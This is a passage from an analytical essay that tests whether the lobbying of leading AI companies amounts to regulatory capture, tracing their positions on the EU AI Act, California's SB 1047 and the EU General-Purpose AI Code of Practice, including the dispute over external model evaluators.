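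OpenAI did not want GPT-3 to be labelled high-risk. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published records of meetings, which TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests, and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model in high-risk ways.

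Perrigo compared these requests with the version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which he called the final text. Parliament still had to negotiate it with the Council, so the table also gives the law as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't make general-purpose systems high-risk by default | No such default; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with evaluations and incident reports for the most capable |
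| Delete an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work | Amendment absent | Duties to label or disclose artificial content |
| Leave out minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems with no material influence on decisions | Exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk |

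OpenAI also asked to be allowed to make quick safety updates to its systems without waiting for a new official assessment. That request is easy to defend on public-interest grounds, since a slow approval process could delay the fix for a known fault.

"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wanted a stricter law. The result did match OpenAI's request, but that doesn't establish that its paper produced the result, because Google and Microsoft had already lobbied for much the same thing. They argued that the burden should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views.

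The timing also makes the contrast with Altman's testimony less stark. The white paper came eight months before the hearing and concerned GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The Future of Life Institute conflates the two periods by dating this lobbying to 2023 and giving GPT-4 as the example. It is consistent to believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a far more capable successor should need a licence.

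The evidence from 2023 is more limited, but it suggests that OpenAI had not changed course. In March its staff showed Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features and stressed the value of learning from models already in use. In May, the month of the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI supported the new category of foundation models, but that category carried fewer duties than the high-risk label it replaced.

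The best explanation for these requests is that OpenAI wanted to avoid costs. If it had mainly wanted to exclude rivals, the high-risk label would have had some appeal, because a company with Microsoft's backing could have paid for compliance more easily than a start-up could. But the label would have covered everything OpenAI sold, and the cost might have exceeded any gain from weaker competition. OpenAI's opposition to the label is therefore only moderate evidence against entry-barrier capture.

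A wish to turn existing practice into law only partly explains the companies' lobbying. OpenAI described its safeguards at length and called them "industry-leading", but it used them to argue for staying outside the strict category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that companies boasted of such measures and then refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

Microsoft's two positions were further apart. It told Brussels that the main burden belonged to whoever put a model to a risky use, then told Washington that the developer of a powerful model should need a licence. But it openly promoted the American blueprint to Europeans that June in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), including the proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls power grids or water systems.

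### Mistral's campaign against the foundation-model rules

By the autumn, the loudest corporate opposition in Europe came from Mistral, a challenger founded in Paris that spring by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. The company had just released its first open-weight model. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the AI Act should regulate products and not the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and lobbied for it. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also objected to binding duties on foundation models.

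Their governments supported them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop all the duties, and the two sides reached a deal in December. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Mistral's first model was far below that threshold, and the law exempts open-source models below it from most of the documentation duties. Lawmakers left much of the practical detail to the later Code of Practice.

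Large and small developers mostly pushed in the same direction, as one would expect if they all wanted lower costs. Mistral fought the duties attached to the foundation-model category. OpenAI had backed that category, so the dispute can look like capture, with a small company fighting rules that a large one supports. But OpenAI backed it to escape something stricter. Meta lobbied for open-source exemptions and against strict obligations for general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute records.

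The French and German governments had their own interest, since each hoped for a national champion in AI. In February 2024 Microsoft, one of the incumbents, announced a small investment in Mistral and a deal to distribute its models, which led some members of the European Parliament to ask whose interests the campaign had served. The deal came after the negotiations and does not show that Microsoft had directed the lobbying.

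### The accusation and the replies

Investors began accusing the leading AI companies of capture within weeks of Altman's testimony. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, wrote that companies were promoting fear because regulation could create a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to explain how sincere campaigners could serve such a cartel.

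Bill Gurley, another venture investor, focused on open source. In a September talk reported by Fortune (2023), he showed a headline about Altman's testimony and said that incumbents were spreading "a negative open-source message" in their meetings with government because open models were their biggest threat. Fortune set his comments beside a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for the company's decision to stop publishing its research openly. The remark gives Gurley's claim some support, although Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work closed, not why it wanted rules for others.

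Two AI scientists made the best-known accusations in October. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, told The Australian Financial Review that the largest firms were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" in the hope of getting tough rules, Business Insider reported. Ng wanted governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices that use AI, and thought rules on the models themselves would slow the field for no good reason.

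In a post that DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He told the scientists who warned of catastrophe that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He argued that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American west coast and in China would control the systems through which people get their information. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that he also saw a motive besides greed, a "superiority complex", by which he meant some companies' belief that only they could be trusted to build AI safely.

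A later Wall Street Journal opinion piece from Andreessen's firm gave the best rebuttal to Altman's exemption for small developers. It argued that large companies could happily support open-source work because the rules would apply as soon as an open model became good enough to compete with theirs.

That argument is sound about the effects of a rule, since a licensing regime with a capability threshold would have been hard on any open-weight developer that reached it. But Carpenter and Moss had warned against inferring a lobbyist's purpose from a rule's effects. The critics also described the companies' requests imprecisely. Among the biggest technology companies, Meta opposed strict rules on models and Google preferred existing regulators to a new licensing body. Microsoft did ask for licences, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, played down the danger of extinction. LeCun's charge fits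 Altman better than Hassabis, whose parent company had not asked for an agency. There is almost no record for Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute found no public information about its lobbying on the AI Act.

Ng's interview set off a public quarrel, covered in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His reply counts against the idea that corporate interest had invented the fear, though companies may still have been exploiting it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that some challengers were also asking for government intervention.

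The accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen and Gurley invested in start-ups, and LeCun worked for the company with the most to lose from rules against open weights. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) observed in December that technology leaders who called for regulation were also lobbying hard for rules that suited them, and did not all want the same rules. Ng and LeCun have continued to make the accusation since, with LeCun directing it at Anthropic in particular, as The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported.

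Altman's emphasis had changed when he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, before friendly senators at a hearing about the race with China. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI. He had given the same warning in 2023, but as a caveat to a request for licences. The change of government and political mood may explain the shift as well as a change of mind would, and OpenAI could make it freely because it had never tied its support for licensing to a bill.

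## 2024: California's SB 1047, the first binding bill

Early in 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill had thresholds, deadlines and penalties, and most of the leading American developers had their headquarters in California, so AI companies could not respond with only general statements of support. All three of the bill's sponsors were advocacy groups rather than AI companies. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI that the nonprofit organised in 2023.

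### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. In its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

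The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model, or modified copies of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, add safeguards and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer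 could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report in redacted form.

Developers would still have tested their own models, and the auditor would have checked only compliance. The bill required no independent evaluation or official permission, and the Assembly committee said that it did not create a licensing regime. But the bill was stricter than the audit law Illinois passed two years later, because the auditor would have checked whether a company met the statute's own duty of reasonable care. A company could not have passed just by following a weak framework.

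The liability rules caused the most argument. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for breaking the law and claim damages. If the breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have claimed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later breach. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first breach and $60 million for a later one. A developer would not have been automatically liable if somebody misused its model. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. The bill would also have voided any contract shifting this liability onto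 customers.

The bill's duty of care was a particular problem for open-weight developers because it extended to modified copies of their models. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it did not forbid anyone to publish a model's weights. In the June version, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill.

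The Assembly committee supported the bill but wrote of this arrangement, "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked figures, which it did not fully trust, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI had said that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. If those figures were right, an outsider could alter a model using less than a ten-millionth as much data as it was originally trained on, and the original developer would be answerable for the result. The committee's remedy was to let a state regulator revise the thresholds from 2027.

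### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter headed "Support if amended". It approved of the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. But it objected to the state judging the protocols before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's own safety framework was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had uncovered "many ambiguities". Officials with no experience of building frontier models might therefore write the wrong tests into law.

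Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Companies would decide what their protocols contained and publish them, and the state would intervene before harm occurred only if a protocol was missing or dishonest, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a substandard protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a third party such as a terrorist had also played a part.

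In mid-August the Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that the legislature finally approved.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing, unimplemented or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties for developers mostly required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
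| Let developers decide what their protocols contain | More flexible, but the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases remained |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in liability | Included, with several other factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | No such division, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete the rule on uniform public prices for computing power and access to models | No such rule |
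| Delete the identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Checks still required |
| Remove references to perjury | No perjury clause |
| Stop courts from ordering the deletion of a model's weights | No explicit power to order deletion |
| Make a fine-tuner responsible only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | $10 million, alongside the computing threshold |
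| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Broad protections that included contractors |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Catch-all still present |

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that lawmakers had amended the bill "following suggestions from the AI company Anthropic". Anthropic's letter, the timing of the amendments and their overlap with the company's suggestions support that account. Few episodes in the lobbying record link a company so closely to changes in a bill, although other critics wanted some of the same changes.

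Not all of the amendments made the bill more lenient. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which records each version of the bill, shows that lawmakers moved the start of yearly audits up from 2028 to 2026. Anthropic had not asked them to remove the audits. Lawmakers also replaced the requirement that protocols provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

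The deleted pricing rule deserves more attention than it received, because it was the part of the bill written most directly for small competitors. It would have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and not discriminate between customers. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had argued for the rule because, it said, Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that start-ups needed. Anthropic correctly said the rule was unrelated to catastrophic risk, and warned of unintended consequences for the market. It also had a commercial interest in the deletion, because it sold access to its own models and Amazon and Google were among its largest investors. Removing a rule that protects rivals is closer to corrosive capture than to entry-barrier capture.

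In Anthropic's second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that it was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

Commentators have described Anthropic's letter to Newsom as either support or neutrality. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". But Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill in the letter, and it discussed what California should do "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". In July the company had promised its support only if lawmakers made all of its amendments, which they had not done. The letter assessed the bill favourably without endorsing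 it, so Newsom could have cited it whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

### What Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk said

Google's registered position was "oppose unless amended". In June, Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's office that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google also told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

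Meta registered only "concerns", but its correspondence was much harsher. In a five-page letter to Wiener that summer, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, criticised the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The first complaint was about testing and the second about open weights. Meta had more at stake than any other developer in the rules on modified copies.

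OpenAI waited until August 21, the day of Amodei's second letter, to write to Wiener, when the amended bill was close to its final votes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed the letter, which was headed "Oppose". OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks were national security matters for federal agencies with the right expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the country against China. It also repeated Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

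Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to California's attorney general and a state board overseeing safety protocols, he did not say that any duty in the protocols was too hard to meet or ask for amendments.

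Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which Altman asked Congress, not the states, for an agency. But the rules OpenAI wanted were now less strict. Altman had asked for licences and tests that a model must pass before release. Kwon did not renew the request for licences in his letter. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI and the voluntary commitments that went with it, which he said had "reinforced our existing practices". He also mentioned OpenAI's endorsement of a bill giving congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that later became CAISI. Congress was not close to passing a testing law, so asking to leave the subject to Washington meant, in practice, asking for no binding rule that year.

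Musk, by contrast, endorsed the bill in August, even though it would soon have covered the models his company xAI was training. He had worried publicly about AI for years and had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He was also suing OpenAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI on safety. Musk's endorsement could reflect sincere concern, a wish to see a competitor regulated, or both.

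### Start-ups, investors and trade groups

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, listed 41 organisations in support and nine against. The supporters were mostly safety groups and research organisations, but included some AI start-ups, such as Imbue and Elicit, and a few small investment firms. All nine opponents were trade or business associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. No frontier developer was listed on either side under its own name.

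That tally is an early count of organisations that chose to write in, and it doesn't measure their resources. Opposition grew quickly after the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Markup reported that more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator complaining of the bill's "vague language". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry".

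Some of these opponents said outright that the bill would favour the largest companies. The Senate analysis quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which argued that the bill was more lenient on models built on top of an incumbent's model than on new ones, and so would "entrench the largest incumbent players". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, warned that the burdens on open-source work would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, was a founder of the AI Alliance and so was helping to fund the argument that the bill favoured large companies.

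Some of the objections from the open-source side came from smaller organizations. On August 8 Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They supported the aim of responsible development but wanted the bill changed "so that it does not harm the open-source community". None of the three was likely to spend $100 million on training a model soon, but they worried that bigger companies might stop publishing models that others could build on. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had also argued that such models help smaller companies get their products to market.

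Critics also exaggerated the bill's penalties. Wiener complained of a "false and absurd claim" by Y Combinator's side that developers would go to prison if a model they released caused harm. The version then under debate required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so deliberately lying to the state could have been a crime, but releasing a model that later caused harm would not have been. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, but the opposition continued.

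On September 6 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of 14 business groups, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association. It said the amendments had dealt with issues "at the edges" but had not addressed most of its core concerns. The first of these was that developers would be liable for harm from a model built on theirs "even if they had no role in building that other model". The Chamber compared them to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever put the engine in a dangerous car.

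The comparison overstated the final bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee and covered only harms that the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled. But it described a real difficulty for open-weight developers, who can't choose their users the way an engine maker can choose its customers.

### The votes and the veto

Astral Codex Ten reports that the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate approved the amended version 29 to 9. It also reports that a poll whose wording both sides had negotiated found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. Google and OpenAI signed letters opposing a popular bill, which a company concerned only with its reputation would have avoided.

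Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this view, since the start-ups had spent months demanding that the bill leave small models alone.

But the California Chamber of Commerce had made almost the same point three weeks earlier. It complained in a letter that a test based on computing power and cost made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper models could still cause critical harms. This doesn't prove that the Chamber persuaded Newsom, who could have found the idea elsewhere. The Assembly committee had said in June that smaller models might one day prove dangerous. Still, the industry did supply an argument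 for stricter coverage while trying to prevent any coverage.

Astral Codex Ten attributed the veto to wealthy investors with ties to the governor, naming Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Its sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, and it presented Conway's influence as plausible, not established. The episode is suggestive evidence of corrosive capture. Companies and investors campaigned against a binding rule and the rule failed, but Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the campaign caused the veto, and an explanation of why the public was worse off without the bill.

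### Testing the capture story

Critics kept calling the bill a scheme by big AI companies while those companies were fighting it. In July, Fortune (2024) reported a worry that regulation would serve a few developers "like OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta". Google had already written to lawmakers to oppose the bill. Astral Codex Ten wrote that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google had proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, called companies resisting regulation of their own products "the most classic story in all of politics" and was surprised that anyone found it odd.

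The three companies' opposition is good evidence against the capture story, but Meta's letter adds very little to it. If closed developers had wanted to use safety rules against open-weight rivals, Meta would have been their main target, and it would have opposed the bill whether or not they had such a plan.

OpenAI's and Google's opposition is more informative, but only to the extent that the bill offered them an advantage over competitors. It offered none over ordinary start-ups, which its $100 million threshold exempted, so even a company keen to exclude rivals might have declined to support it. But it would have given OpenAI an advantage over Meta by making it legally risky for Meta to give away the kind of model that OpenAI was selling. OpenAI could have stayed silent and let Meta, its strongest open-weight competitor, take the blame for killing a popular safety bill. Instead, it wrote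 to oppose the bill, which suggests that it cared more about avoiding regulation than about burdening Meta.

Defenders of the capture story can reply that the companies opposed the bill's liability rules, not its testing requirements. If so, SB 1047 reveals little about their attitude to testing mandates, and they might still welcome one that didn't expose them to lawsuits. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* also treated the central issue as whether the AI or its user should be held responsible for harm. This reply is strongest for the trade associations, which put liability first, and for open-weight developers, whose difficulty with modified copies even the Assembly committee acknowledged.

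The liability argument is weaker for the individual companies. OpenAI's letter never mentions liability. Sherman's complaint about nonexistent standards was an objection to testing, and so was Anthropic's July request that the state not enforce the content of safety protocols. Anthropic wanted the bill to rely more on liability. A company may leave its real reasons out of a letter. But if OpenAI had mainly feared penalties, it would probably have softened its stance after the August amendments, which mostly confined those penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, or asked for further limits, as Anthropic had. Kwon asked for neither further limits nor a rewritten liability clause.

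Liability and testing are also hard to separate, because the bill made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and careful testing was a large part of reasonable care. A company that objects to being sued over inadequate tests is therefore also objecting to an enforceable testing mandate. SB 53, California's milder 2025 bill, is a better test of the liability explanation because it left out these liability rules.

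Another reply is that the bill would have helped the incumbents even though they disliked it, which is possible under the theory of raising rivals' costs. Chamber of Progress's version of this argument is weak. The supposed bias against new models would have affected a start-up only after it had spent more than $100 million training one, and by then it would hardly have been small. The argument about open weights is much stronger. If the bill had led Meta to keep its largest future models private, start-ups that built on free models would have had to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access. Nobody can say how likely that was, because the bill never took effect and Meta's models at the time were below the threshold.

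This reply gives a reason to think the bill might have damaged competition, which was a fair reason to oppose it or to redraft the section on modified copies. But the capture claim is that the leading companies wanted such a law and worked to obtain it. Any benefit the bill would have brought OpenAI and Google isn't evidence for that claim, because both companies tried to stop the bill.

Anthropic is a better candidate for the accusation of regulatory capture, because it wanted a version of the bill to pass. It told Newsom that the burden was "feasible" for "companies like ours", and that some competitors had no safety protocol or were vague about the one they had. The law would have made those competitors catch up. Anthropic also preferred a form of liability that covered harm done by third parties. This would have been harder on open developers than on closed ones like Anthropic, because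 an open developer can't cut off a user.

Most of Anthropic's requests, however, would have made the bill lighter for every developer. A company trying to burden its rivals would have had little reason to abolish the regulator or let each company write its own protocol. Anthropic also asked for a power to raise the computing threshold, which would have released some competitors from the law. The requests fit best with a wish to turn existing practice into law. Anthropic backed a duty to have the kind of framework it already had, wanted the quality of that framework to count in its favour in court, and resisted state control over its contents. A company that was sincerely concerned about catastrophe but distrusted the state's expertise could have written much the same letter, and the liability Anthropic volunteered for would have been a serious risk to a young company. The request to delete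 the pricing rule is the only one that neither motive explains well, and Anthropic's commercial interest in it is hard to overlook.

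## 2025 and 2026: the EU Code of Practice

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the Code of Practice. Unlike California, the EU already had a testing law, the AI Act, so the companies could no longer defeat the duty to test in Europe. They could still influence how much work testing involved and whether outsiders would take part.

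The Act sets testing and reporting duties for models with "systemic risk" but leaves most of the method to the Code. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties. The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

### What the Code requires before a release

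The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement published with the final text, the Code's drafters said they had assumed the chapter would cover five to 15 companies (reproduced in Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

Before a company releases a model more capable than its last one, it must have a safety framework with measurable levels of risk and must show the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. It must then assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people. For each, the company tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it isn't, the company may not release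 the model.

The company normally sends the AI Office a report by the day of release. The report contains the test results, the reasons for releasing the model and at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant test. The Code is not a licensing regime, because the company decides whether to release the model and doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report first.

The company must also have external evaluators test the model, a requirement that goes well beyond the audit law Illinois passed in 2026. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control. The company must give them adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

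A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which among other things means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This is little help to a company releasing its most capable model yet. The second is when the company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify itself to the AI Office. This exception could become a loophole if good evaluators stay scarce, because the company runs the search itself.

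After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access as well, unless the model again counts as similarly safe. The company may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the public sees much less than the regulator does, because companies publish only summaries of their own reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

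### The fight over outside evaluators

The Code included a duty to use outside testers from its first draft, in November 2024, which called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted at the time that the Act itself contained no such requirement. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble lets providers test internally or externally, as appropriate.

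That gap became the companies' main legal argument. In April, an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) also objected that the draft introduced requirements the Act did not envisage, such as external evaluators. The objection is reasonable as a reading of the Act, but it has less force against a voluntary code, since a company that wants to rely on its own tests can decline to sign and defend those tests to the AI Office.

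The second draft followed on December 19, 2024, and the companies attacked it as a whole. Germany publishes papers that lobbyists send to its ministries and parliament, and Google's register entry on the Code (2024) and Microsoft's on the AI Act (2024) give the dates and recipients of several. On February 10, Microsoft told the economics ministry in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that "substantial revisions are necessary". A week later, Google sent the finance ministry its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl.

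The draft also had critics outside the companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, took a position between those who considered it tyrannical overreach and those who considered it toothless (Brundage, *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). He thought the drafts were becoming more specific and coherent.

In March 2025 the drafters gave way on several points, but not on external assessment. The third draft dropped the performance indicators by which companies would have measured their compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers "to self-exclude from independent external assessment".

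Supporters of the duty thought it was still in danger. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called it arguably the most contentious measure in the process and described "mounting opposition from industry representatives". They argued that a company testing its own model has great discretion over the method and so can bias the result. EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices, machinery and the largest online platforms.

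Microsoft replied to the third draft on April 8 with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, five pages of specific amendments. The table compares some of them with the final Code.

| Microsoft's request, April 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional, and encourage it before release only if the model poses additional risks, the company lacks the expertise and qualified assessors can be found | External evaluation required, unless the model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one or the search for evaluators fails |
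| Put less emphasis on giving evaluators deep access to the model | "Adequate" access, including where appropriate to the model's internal workings |
| Remove a separate assessment due four weeks after the company notifies the regulator of a model | No such assessment, but the company must have confirmed its framework by then |
| Remove required qualifications for the company's own testing teams | A list of "indicative" qualifications, such as a PhD or three years' relevant work |
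| Take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every company must assess | Still on the list |
| Remove reporting of near misses | Reported only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident |

Microsoft argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders could do the work, and that compulsory assessments would use up limited resources "without clear value". The shortage of evaluators was real enough for the drafters to write an exception for it. But Microsoft's condition about expertise would have let the company avoid the duty almost entirely, because it could nearly always say that its own staff knew enough. In 2023, when evaluators were hardly more plentiful, the company's blueprint for Washington had included testing by outside experts before release.

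Microsoft's other two conditions resemble the exceptions in the final Code, but this doesn't show that Microsoft obtained them. Soder and Oueslati, who wanted the duty, had proposed in March to exempt any company that found no qualified assessor in a four-week search, which is as long as the Code's twenty business days.

European trade associations focused on the paperwork. Twelve of them called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained about its reporting obligations (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*). The German association Bitkom found the final text simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still warned of difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy (Bitkom, *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter*, 2025).

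### Access to the drafters

The companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that nearly 400 organisations took part, but only the model providers were invited to dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen of the invited providers, almost half, were American companies. Campaign groups had to submit questions through an app and rely on others to vote for them. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they were told that only minor changes were still possible. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders".

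In June, a recently retired Commission official and a policy researcher wrote that leading American companies had also received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text (Nemitz and Oueslati, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code that spring.

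Some of this access was defensible, because people drafting technical rules for a few companies need to know how those companies work. A researcher at the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

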